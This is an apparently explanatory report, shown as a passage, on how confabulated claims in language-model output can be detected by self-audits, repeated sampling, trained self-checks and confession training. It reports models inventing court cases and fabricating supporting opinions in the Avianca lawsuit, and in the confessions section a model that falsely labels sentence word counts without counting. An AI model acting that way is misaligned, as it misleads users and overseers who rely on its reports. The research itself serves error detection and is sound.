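# Detecting confabulated claims in language model output: self-checks, fresh critics, model panels and document look-up

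## What is a confabulated claim, and how can one be checked?

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that have learned from an enormous body of text to continue whatever text they receive. Much of what they write is correct, but they sometimes invent a date, a quotation or a scientific paper and present it as confidently as everything else. This is usually called hallucination. Some psychiatrists dislike the word because a hallucination is a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. *Hallucination or Confabulation?* (Smith, Greaves and Panch, 2023) proposed using the clinical term "confabulation" instead, and *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) makes the same case at more length. Patients with severe memory loss sometimes confabulate, which means they fill a gap with a made-up memory that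 fits the rest of their story, and they believe it. Chatbots resemble these patients only in their behaviour, because the underlying mechanisms are quite different.

In a 2023 lawsuit against the airline Avianca, the plaintiff's two lawyers used ChatGPT for legal research. Their brief cited *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a decision no court ever issued, and at least five other fake decisions. When the other side and the judge questioned the cases, the lawyers at first stood by them and filed what they said were copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had written those too, and they contained more fake citations. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

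Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions about invented material. It held 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 by 23 November. Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated content, so the figure counts filings that somebody caught. The pace has slowed during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the slowdown to better models and tools, and does not consider the problem a major one. Some of the fall may also be because recent cases have not yet been added to the database.

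Invented references are a bigger problem in science than in court filings, at least by number. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four research archives. Some references match no known work because of typing errors and similar mistakes, so the team counted only the excess over the failure rate from before chatbots. Projecting from data up to August, they estimate that there were 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. They also traced preprints with unmatched references to the journals that later published them, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Journal referees have much less reason to look up a citation than an opposing lawyer does.

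### Why a model invents

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cause of confabulation in each of the two stages of language model training. In the opening example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

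In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It learns spelling and grammar almost perfectly because they follow patterns. Birthdays don't follow a pattern, so a model trained on thousands of sentences about birthdays can write one in the right form for an obscure person, but it has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates.

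Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound. Take a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them random errors, and sort it with the model's own probabilities: whatever the model considers likely enough counts as valid. Call the share of the pile that this procedure sorts wrongly err_iiv (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then the share of errors in what the model itself writes, err, obeys

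$$\text{err} \;\geq\; 2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is, which the authors argue is small after pretraining. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates to each right one, so the fraction is tiny. If the model has no idea of the dates, its sorting is a coin toss, err_iiv is about one half, and the bound comes out close to 1. Nearly every birthday it states will be wrong. A related result concerns facts that the training text contains only once. If a fifth of the birthdays in it appear a single time, a pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

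*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, also traces confabulation to statistical prediction and gives next-word prediction as its example. Kalai and colleagues say that writing one word at a time is irrelevant, because people speak that way too. Their bound covers any model fitted to the distribution of a language. A second model used as a checker will therefore tend to lack the same rare facts if it was fitted to much the same text.

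The second stage, post-training, is meant to reduce hallucination but often reinforces it. Developers tune models to do well on benchmarks, and most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with even a one per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the journal version of Kalai and colleagues' paper, takes its title from this second stage and describes both stages in its abstract. OpenAI, where three of the original paper's four authors worked, concludes in its own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucination is avoidable because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain. If that is right, the uncertainty is present somewhere in the model even when the answer does not show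 it, and a check might detect it.

Citations are among the claims a model is most likely to confabulate, because their rigid form is easy to reproduce and most of them are rare in the training text. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models, several of them small and all without web search, for references in four academic fields, then checked the references against three scholarly databases. The share classed as invented ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models did worse when asked for "recent" work than for "seminal" work, as one would expect if scarcity in the training text is the cause. Invented citations often combine real authors with a made-up title, which makes them hard to spot by eye.

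### Two meanings of "confabulation"

Researchers use the word in a narrow sense and a broad one, and anybody comparing detection results has to know which is in play.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation narrowly, as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. Arbitrary means that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. For example, when asked repeatedly for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. The definition excludes errors that a model makes consistently because its training text contained them, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

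In the broad sense, a confabulated claim is any plausible invention. NIST's definition covers all false content that a system states with confidence. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026) applies the word to any fluent and plausible scientific text that is factually wrong. Its test items are answers that people wrote on a Reddit science forum and that a language model then deliberately corrupted, for instance by changing "DNA" to "RNA". Because these errors were planted and did not come from a failure of memory, a good score on them is evidence that a checker can spot planted mistakes.

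This report uses "confabulated claim" in the broad sense, to mean a specific statement that a model presents as fact without a basis in its sources or in what it has reliably learned. "Hallucination" is the looser everyday word, and it also covers problems such as a summary that strays from its source.

The choice of definition matters because the narrow one covers only errors that vary between runs, which are the errors that repeated sampling can detect. Suppose someone puts the lawyers' question to ChatGPT ten times. If *Varghese* appears once and the other runs give nine other case names, the variation reveals the invention. Farquhar and colleagues built their method on this (the next section covers repeated sampling). If *Varghese* appears all ten times, the method treats the consistency as confidence and passes the claim. Under the narrow definition this isn't a miss, because a stable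 error isn't a confabulation, but the judge reading the brief still gets a fake case. A catch rate measured on arbitrary errors will therefore probably overstate how well a method catches inventions in general.

A model that repeats a popular myth from its training text is misinformed, and de Boer and colleagues do not call that confabulation. A model that makes up birthdays will be right about once in 365 tries, and under the definition above even those correct answers are confabulated. The philosophical article *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning* makes a similar argument about human memory, that falsity should not be part of the definition because the same confabulatory process can produce a true result or a false one. Experimenters can seldom observe the process, but they can grade whether a claim is false. Most published catch rates are therefore for false claims, which include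 repeated myths but not lucky guesses.

### True, supported, known

Much confusion about checking comes from running together three questions about a claim.

Whether it is true depends on the world. No court decided *Varghese*, so the citation is false, whatever anyone has written about it.

Whether a claim is supported depends on which text one consults. Court records do not support the citation, but the "copy" of the opinion that the lawyers filed does. ChatGPT had made up both the citation and the copy. Support is evidence of truth only to the extent that the source is reliable. A claim can also be true but unsupported, as when a summary adds a correct fact that is not in its source. Wang and colleagues call agreement with the world "factuality" and agreement with the source "faithfulness". Some theoretical work defines hallucination without reference to truth. In the framework that *Innovation*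 (2026) builds on, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that are absent from Wikipedia.

Even when a model is given a source document, it can make claims that the document does not support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a leaderboard, run by the company Vectara, that measures how often models hallucinate when summarising a document they are given. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, had a lower rate than any of them.

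A model knows a fact, in the sense used here, if it dependably gives the right answer across repetitions and rewordings. A claim can be true and supportable even when the model that made it doesn't know it. For example, DeepSeek-V3 did not know Adam Kalai's birthday. If it had printed the right date by chance, the claim would have been true, and a birth certificate would have supported it.

### What each check can see

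The four checks that the rest of the discussion compares differ mainly in what information reaches the judge.

In a self-audit, the model that wrote the answer checks its own claims with the whole conversation still in context, including the user's question, any files the user supplied and any search results. It can therefore detect that a figure in its answer differs from the one in a file. But it has no more information about an invented case such as *Varghese* than it had when it wrote the name. When ChatGPT was used to back up its own claim in the Avianca case, it produced forged opinions. That is a reason for caution about self-audits, though not a fair test of them.

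A fresh-session critique gives the finished text to the same model without the earlier conversation. The critic can't tell who wrote the text and has no earlier answer to defend. But it also lacks the user's question and files, so it can't tell a number the user supplied from one the model made up. It also knows no more about the subject, such as aviation law, than the model did when it wrote the text.

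A panel puts the claim to two or more different models. This can help because another company's model may have been trained on cases that the first one was not. It helps less when the case is invented. No model can recall *Varghese* as a real ruling, but models also fail to recall some obscure rulings that do exist, so it is hard to tell from a failure of recall whether a case is fake or just obscure. A panel also does harm if its members rate the same fake as plausible, because their agreement then looks like confirmation.

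A document check compares a claim with text from an outside source. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) recommends this to lawyers. Few methods work better for checking whether a case exists, since a search of the records will show that *Varghese* is not there. The result depends on the quality of the index, however. Naser had another model search the web for 75 references that the databases had failed to confirm, and eight turned out to be real.

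A legal citation implies that the case exists, that it contains the quoted words, and that it stands for what the brief says it does. Charlotin's entry for the Avianca case lists fabricated cases, a false quotation and misrepresented case law as separate items. A sentence that is true only if several parts are all true is a compound claim. Finding the case in an index is the easiest check, but it confirms only that the case exists.

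### How to measure a check

Suppose a batch of model-written documents contains 1,000 factual claims, 100 confabulated and 900 correct. A check flags 70 of the confabulated claims, wrongly flags 90 of the correct ones, and passes the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Correct | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, also called recall or sensitivity, is the share of confabulated claims that the check flags, here 70 out of 100, or 70%. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%.

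Neither number measures how likely a flagged claim is to be confabulated. Of the 160 flags, 70 are right, which is 44%, so an editor who checks every flagged claim will find nothing wrong with more than half of them. Among the 840 claims that passed, 30 are confabulated, about one in 28. These proportions depend on how many claims in the batch are confabulated, even if the check stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 claims were confabulated, the same check would raise 112 flags, and 14 of them would be right. The share of claims flagged also doesn't measure how often the model confabulates. In the table, 16% of claims are flagged but 10% are confabulated, so a study that reports the flagged share as a confabulation rate has to correct it for the checker's errors.

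Plain accuracy is a poor summary of how well a check works. This check gives the right verdict on 880 claims, or 88%, but a check that never flagged anything would score 90%. Researchers therefore prefer balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims caught and the share of good claims passed. This check catches 70% and passes 90%, so it scores 80%, while the check that never flags anything scores 50%. However, checks with the same balanced accuracy can make different errors. A more suspicious check that caught 90% of bad claims and wrongly flagged 30% of good ones would also score 80%, but it would miss only 10 confabulations and raise 360 flags. A law firm might prefer this second check, while a newsroom on deadline might prefer the first because it raises fewer flags to review.

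Many checks give each claim a score, such as the probability that it is correct, and the user chooses the cut-off below which a claim is flagged. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such scores separate correct from incorrect claims without fixing a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The check in the table gives only two possible scores, flag or pass. If one correct and one confabulated claim are drawn at random, the check passes the correct one and flags the confabulated one with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, and gives both the same verdict with probability 0.34. The AUROC is therefore 0.63 + 0.34/2 = 0.80, the same as the balanced accuracy. With finer scores the two figures usually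 differ, and a high AUROC does not guarantee that a particular cut-off will work well.

The numbers in the example are close to real results for checking whether a given document supports a claim. Hobbs and Hinson tested two commercial models on this task, using 29,320 claims from eleven datasets. Each model caught about 67% of the unsupported claims and passed about 89% of the supported ones. The models were given the right document every time, but someone checking *Varghese* first has to find the document or establish that there is none.

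## Can a model tell which of its own claims it made up?

A self-audit needs no documents and no second model, so it usually needs the fewest resources of the four checks. It can work only if something measurable in the model differs between claims it has a basis for and claims it makes up. Kalai and colleagues' birthday example gives some reason to expect such a difference. A model that has not learned a person's birthday spreads its probability over many dates, while one that has learned it puts nearly all of its probability on one date. Researchers have tried to detect this difference by asking the model whether its answer is true, by asking it the same question many times and comparing the answers, and by training it to check and report on what it wrote.

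### Asking whether the answer is true

The best-known version of the first method is P(True). The model first answers a question. A second prompt repeats the question and the answer, and asks the same model whether the answer is correct, "True" or "False". Before a language model writes a word it assigns a probability to every possible next word, so a program can read off the probability of "True" without waiting for the reply. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, adds up the probabilities of the different spellings of "True" (with a capital, with a leading space and so on), does the same for "False", and computes

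$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p_{\text{True}}}{p_{\text{True}} + p_{\text{False}}}$$

If the spellings of "True" have a total probability of 0.60 and those of "False" have 0.20, the score is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They found that larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions in the right format, so answers given a probability of 80% were right about 80% of the time. P(True) worked better still when the model saw several of its own attempts before judging one of them. Later work tested whether models could also correct their answers, with discouraging results. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang and colleagues, 2023) found that models told to review their reasoning without outside feedback did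 not reliably improve it and sometimes made it worse. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, concluded that self-correction works well with reliable outside feedback, but that nobody had shown it working with a prompted model's own feedback except on unusually suitable tasks. Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, since a model may give a wrong birthday a low score even when it can't produce the right one.

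P(True) requires a second prompt, so whether it is worth using depends on what else is available. One alternative is the probability the model assigned to its answer when it first produced it, which requires no extra prompt. Phalod compared the two on five small models, with between about one and eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set by training), using multiple-choice tests of school science (ARC-Challenge) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A program computed the probability each model assigned to each option and took the most probable option as the model's choice, so the models did not write answers. Because options are several word pieces long, they can be scored in two ways. LL-AVG averages the log-probabilities of the pieces, and LL-SUM adds them. The self-check then asked the model whether the option chosen by LL-AVG was correct.

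The table gives the AUROC of each score, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Science: LL-AVG | Science: self-check | Science: LL-SUM | Misconceptions: LL-AVG | Misconceptions: self-check | Misconceptions: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
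| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

Qwen-7B's self-check beats LL-AVG on both tests, by a large margin on science and a small one on misconceptions. But on misconceptions, LL-SUM scores 0.742 for the same model, compared with 0.667 for the self-check, and it needs no second prompt. The comparison is slightly uneven because Phalod grades LL-SUM on the options it picks itself, which are not always the ones LL-AVG picks. If a user wants no more than one in ten of the answers they keep to be wrong, they can keep at most 46% of Qwen-7B's science answers with the self-check and 33% with LL-SUM. On misconceptions, they can keep at most 0.3% with the self-check and 12% with LL-SUM.

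Some models got worse, and TinyLlama's score of 0.363 on misconceptions means it usually scored its wrong answers higher than its right ones. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model also picked the right option on only 28% of the science questions, which is close to guessing, and a model that can barely answer a question probably has little basis for judging its answer. The wording of the self-check also mattered. When Phalod rephrased it as an audit, Qwen-1.5B's score on misconceptions rose from 0.548 to 0.620.

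Phalod suggests that a model may detect its own shaky reasoning and still miss a false claim that reads fluently. That would fit the table, since misconceptions come from the training text and the model relies on the same training to answer both prompts. But the two tests also differ in other ways, and Phalod offers this only as an interpretation. The models were also choosing from a list, not inventing claims, so the results are evidence about self-judgement in general and only indirectly about confabulation.

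In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two much newer models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash, on trivia questions that they had to answer in their own words. The team had no access to word probabilities, so each model stated its confidence as a number. Confidence stated along with the answer had an AUROC of 0.937 for Sonnet and 0.956 for DeepSeek. Asking for the probability in a second call gave 0.959 and 0.920. These scores are far better than any in Phalod's table, but they are based on only 99 questions, of which Sonnet got eight wrong and DeepSeek nine, so one more confident error would change them noticeably.

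In the study, rewording the request for a probability while keeping the answer fixed moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8. The benchmark also marked several correct answers as confidently wrong, such as "James Hazell" where the key had "Hazell". Correcting the labels raised the models' measured accuracy by three or four points and made them look much better calibrated.

The team also had DeepSeek write 100 short claims about 20 people and rate its confidence in each claim. Wikipedia contradicted only five of the claims. The average confidence was 0.83 on those five and 0.92 on the claims Wikipedia supported, and one of the five false claims had a confidence of at least 0.90. This test is the part of the study closest to everyday confabulation, but five false claims are too few to estimate a catch rate.

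### Asking the question again

A checker can ask the model the original question several times and see whether the answers agree, instead of asking for a verdict. The share of answers that match the most common one is the model's self-consistency. This is easy to compute when the answers are numbers or multiple-choice letters. In ordinary prose, the same fact can be worded in many ways, so Farquhar and colleagues use semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

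The model first answers the question several times, usually ten, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Asked which country has fado as its national music, "Portugal" and "Fado is the national music of Portugal" go together. The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, gives the simplest version:

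$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

where p_k is the share of answers in group k. Take the cancer drug sotorasib again, and suppose that six of ten answers name the right protein variant and four name the wrong one. Then

$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) \approx 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67$$

H ranges from 0, when all ten answers agree, to ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten differ. DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday give ln 3, or 1.10, the highest value for three answers. Without the grouping step, ten differently worded statements of one correct fact would also score 2.30, and the check would flag the fact.

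Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Its AUROC averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. They consider 0.790 a lower bound for the inconsistent errors they want to detect, because the tests also contained consistent errors, which the method cannot detect. The step that groups answers by meaning also makes mistakes. For one question about a launch date, some answers gave the full date and others only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

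Longer texts need more work because a model that rewrites a biography may discuss the person's family one time and their career the next, and that difference doesn't show whether either version is accurate. The team therefore split each biography into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and collected three new answers to every question. On 150 claims about 21 people, this method beat both P(True) and simply asking a model to judge the claim, but it takes many calls to the model for each sentence.

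A score that takes less computation may do as well. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) describes a method that measures how spread out the model's word probabilities were while it wrote a single answer, and combines the average spread with the highest. Over eight question sets and ten models, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of methods that sample many answers. Like LL-SUM, it needs access to the word probabilities. Anyone who proposes a computationally heavy self-audit should at least show that it beats such scores.

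It isn't settled whether comparing a model's repeated answers detects made-up claims better than asking the model how confident it is. In Meyer and colleagues' test, agreement with three further answers had an AUROC of only 0.790 for Sonnet and 0.765 for DeepSeek, far below that of the models' stated confidence. Three answers allow only four possible scores, and the team matched them by wording, so semantic entropy with ten samples might have done better. Newer models may also be better at stating their confidence. Farquhar and colleagues had already noticed that P(True) improved with model size.

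### When a model agrees with itself and is wrong

Repeated sampling cannot catch an error that the model repeats. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how common such errors are on hard questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course each asked GPT-4.1 family models a set of questions, 50 times per question, for a total of 265,000 answers. About half the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level, four-option multiple-choice science questions, and the rest came from a mathematics competition.

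On 77% of the science questions, the largest model, GPT-4.1, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time. That answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. Across all the science questions, its most common answer was wrong about 52% of the time, so keeping only the high-agreement answers lowered the error rate by about four percentage points. The same filter helped more with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini when it reasoned step by step, lowering its error rate from 42% to 28%.

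These figures need some qualification. Part of GPT-4.1's agreement with itself was on the letter of an option rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer kept the same content through the shuffles for only 56% of them. Some of the answer keys may also be wrong, and GPT-4.1 is an old model. Newer ones get more questions of this kind right. In a smaller check, Ding asked three Claude models 48 questions, ten times each. High-agreement answers were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus agreed with itself more than Sonnet did, but was slightly less accurate.

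Meyer and colleagues found the same thing on easier questions. Four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight were supported by all three further answers.

Rewording the question exposes some errors that plain repetition misses. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two models, of 8 and 12 billion parameters, factual questions in up to 30 wordings, with varied instructions and settings. They use "confabulation" for an error that no rewording fixes, which is nearly the opposite of Farquhar and colleagues' definition, so this section calls it a "persistent error" instead. When the models had to answer, 36% of their wrong answers were persistent, and 62% became correct under at least one variation.

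The researchers then added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know". The persistent share fell from 36% to 4%, while the share in a separate category for expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. That category is broad, because a single admission of uncertainty under any of the tested conditions is enough to qualify. Even so, inviting the model to decline is one of the easiest self-audits to run, and it led the model to express doubt about most of the answers that rewording could not fix.

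The remaining 4% are errors that the models asserted even when they were free to decline. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of these on average, though results varied widely between detectors. Methods that use a model's internal activations detected persistent errors better than methods that use its text, but they require access to those activations, which customers of commercial chatbots don't have.

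An early invention can also make later ones look more certain. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) had four small Qwen3 models write long answers, checked the claims on the web, and compared the first claim in a run of unsupported claims with those directly after it. The later claims had 28% to 34% lower semantic entropy and were nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). Chakrabarti explains this as the model treating its own invention as part of the text it has to continue. In the Avianca case, the model would have been uncertain when it produced the name "Varghese", but less so when it added a court and docket number to fit that name. If a check flags one detail of a passage, it is therefore sensible to suspect the details after it even when they pass, though Chakrabarti did not test this rule.

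False material from outside the model has a similar effect. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had a model rewrite the supporting passages for a set of questions to include plausible errors. Given these passages, three mid-sized models gave mostly wrong answers to many questions they had mostly answered correctly without a passage, and their measured uncertainty stayed low. A bad search result can therefore corrupt both an answer and the self-audit that follows it.

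### Training a model to audit itself

In *Do I Really Know?*, Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) train the model to check each answer before giving it, whereas the methods so far use the model as it is. Their method, VeriFY, builds a worked example from each training question. The model first answers the question. A larger model then writes a related question that probes the answer, for instance by rephrasing the original or asking about something it implies. The model answers the new question without seeing its first answer, then answers the original question again with the new question and answer in view. The example ends with the answer if the larger model judges the two answers to the original question consistent, and with a refusal if not. After training, the model does all these steps by itself.

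Many of these examples contain false answers that the model might learn, so the team left those answers visible but did not train the model to write them. They also discarded every example in which the first answer was wrong and the second was consistent with it. This avoids teaching the model to associate consistency with error, but it also leaves the training without examples of errors that the model makes consistently, which repeated sampling fails to catch.

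The table shows results on trivia questions for two of the eight models, as percentages of all questions. "Refusal training" teaches a model to decline the questions it used to get wrong. With "repeated sampling", the model declines when several of its answers disagree.

| | Correct | Wrong | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, original | 77.0 | 22.0 | – |
| with refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
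| with repeated sampling | 74.0 | 11.3 | 4.4 |
| with VeriFY | 74.7 | 10.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, original | 55.5 | 40.5 | – |
| with refusal training | 33.5 | 5.7 | 22.3 |
| with repeated sampling | 14.8 | 1.7 | 40.6 |
| with VeriFY | 52.2 | 19.1 | 5.8 |

For Gemma-2-9B, VeriFY removes a little over half of the wrong answers and withholds about 6% of the right ones. These figures only approximate its catch rate and false-alarm rate, because the training also changed some answers. Across all eight models, the versions that excluded false answers from the learning withheld correct answers to between 4.5% and 9.2% of questions. Some users, such as lawyers, would probably accept losing those correct answers to avoid more wrong ones, but someone playing a quiz would not.

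On Gemma-2-9B, repeated sampling does almost as well as VeriFY and requires no training. VeriFY's clear advantage is on the small Qwen and Llama models, which often failed to judge whether their own samples agreed. VeriFY also helps less on harder material. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it raised the share of correct answers among those Gemma-2-9B gave from 44% to about 55%.

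Another experiment suggests that the training teaches a model something about its own gaps in knowledge. When the team trained Gemma-2-9B on examples generated by Qwen2.5-7B, a model from a different company, Gemma declined to answer only 1.5% of questions. Examples based on Qwen's uncertainty apparently did little to teach Gemma when to decline.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different kind of training, which the company tested on a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty. The model earns a reward for honestly admitting a fault, and the confession's score has no effect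 on the reward for the answer.

Across a set of tests meant to provoke misbehaviour, including hallucination, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4%. This is not the miss rate, because it also depends on how often the model misbehaved. If the model had misbehaved in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess to 22% of its misbehaviour. If it had misbehaved in half of them, the figure would be about 9%.

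Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare a model's confessions before and after training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had behaved badly, the trained model was much more likely to say outright that it had failed an instruction, while the untrained model often said it was unsure. They argue that the training works because an admission is easy to verify. In their main example, the user asks for sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and the model labels its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" without counting. If it later admits this, a judge only has to count the words to check the admission.

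An invented court case is harder to catch with a confession because the evidence against it is not in the conversation, and checking a confession that reports no problems takes as much work as checking the answer itself. OpenAI found that almost all the cases where a model failed to confess came from real confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. A model that has made up a citation may well not realise it has done so. Confessions therefore look better suited to catching shortcuts that leave a trace in the model's working than false beliefs about the world. The list of uncertainties in a confession might still catch some invented facts, but the published summaries do not give a separate catch rate for them.

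Models also admit to things they haven't done. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to inventing citations in 8 of 40 relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to do so. Two Qwen models each admitted to it in 1 of 40. Some of these admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do invent citations. But Llama admitted equally often to a concern for animal welfare that it had not been trained to have. This suggests that it tends to say yes when asked about a fault.

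### How much an approval is worth

Brilliant (2026), in *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs*, works out how much a reader learns when a self-audit approves a claim. Bayes' rule says that an approval multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

$$\frac{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{approve} \mid \text{false})}$$

The base-2 logarithm of this ratio is the evidence in bits, and one bit doubles the odds. Suppose the checker approves 99% of false claims. The top of the fraction can't be more than 1, so the ratio is at most 1/0.99, about 1.0101, and the evidence is at most about 0.014 bits. If 900 of 1,000 claims are correct, the odds for a random claim are 9 to 1. An approval from this checker raises them to at most 9.09 to 1, so the probability that the claim is true rises from 90% to at most 90.09%.

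The bound applies only to approvals. If the same checker approves every true claim, any claim it flags must be false, even though it flags only one false claim in a hundred. The 99% miss rate is also assumed rather than measured. Some detectors missed about half of Kim and colleagues' most stubborn errors. At that miss rate, an approval gives at most about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds that a claim is true.

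Repeating the audit adds the same amount of information each time only if the runs err independently. The check from the worked example in the previous section passes 90% of correct claims and 30% of confabulated ones, so one approval multiplies the odds that a claim is correct by 3, from 9 to 1 to 27 to 1, or 96.4%. Three independent approvals multiply the original odds by 27, which gives 243 to 1, or 99.6%. But if the check makes the same decision about a claim every time, the second and third approvals add no information, and the probability stays at 96.4%. A reader who treats them as independent will believe that about one approved claim in 244 is false, when the true figure is one in 28.

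Brilliant puts this in general terms with a hidden variable Z, which stands for the blind spot that a claim falls into, such as a kind of reasoning or a subject that the model handles badly. Let T be whether the claim is true, G the text of the claim, and A₁ to A_k the verdicts of k audits. The key assumption is that once G and Z are fixed, the verdicts carry no further information about T. In other words, everything the audits can reveal about the truth comes through the blind spot they share. It follows that

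$$I(T; A_1, \ldots, A_k \mid G) \;\leq\; I(T; Z \mid G)$$

where I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The proof takes two steps. By the assumption, someone who knew Z would learn nothing more about T from the verdicts, so Z and the verdicts together reveal exactly as much as Z alone. The verdicts by themselves can't reveal more than the verdicts and Z together, so they can't reveal more than Z. The right-hand side does not contain k, so the limit stays the same however many audits one runs.

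Brilliant also concludes that repeated approvals are worth no more than a single one when the errors are strongly coupled. That holds if every audit would give the same verdict, but the inequality itself is weaker. If a single audit is noisy, repeating it averages out the noise and brings the total closer to the limit, which is why semantic entropy with ten samples can beat a single reading. Repetition can't go beyond the limit, however. On 28% of Ding's science questions, GPT-4.1 gave every participant who tried the question a wrong answer with high agreement, and more samples would not have helped.

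The independence assumption fails, to the checker's advantage, whenever an audit brings in information the model lacked when it wrote the claim. Such information can come from running code, looking up a case in the court records or, even in a self-audit, going back to a file the user supplied. A judge with different blind spots also weakens the assumption. Brilliant expects a fresh session of the same model to weaken it somewhat, because the reasoning that led to the error is gone, although the training that left the gap is the same.

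## Does the same model find more errors in a fresh session?

A fresh-session critique uses the same model as a self-audit, so it adds no knowledge. If it catches more errors, the reason must be something the new session leaves out. The usual hypothesis is that the conversation that produced a text anchors the reviewer. It contains the user's instructions, the model's reasoning and often earlier drafts, which mostly support the text as it stands, so a model that sees them will tend to approve the text.

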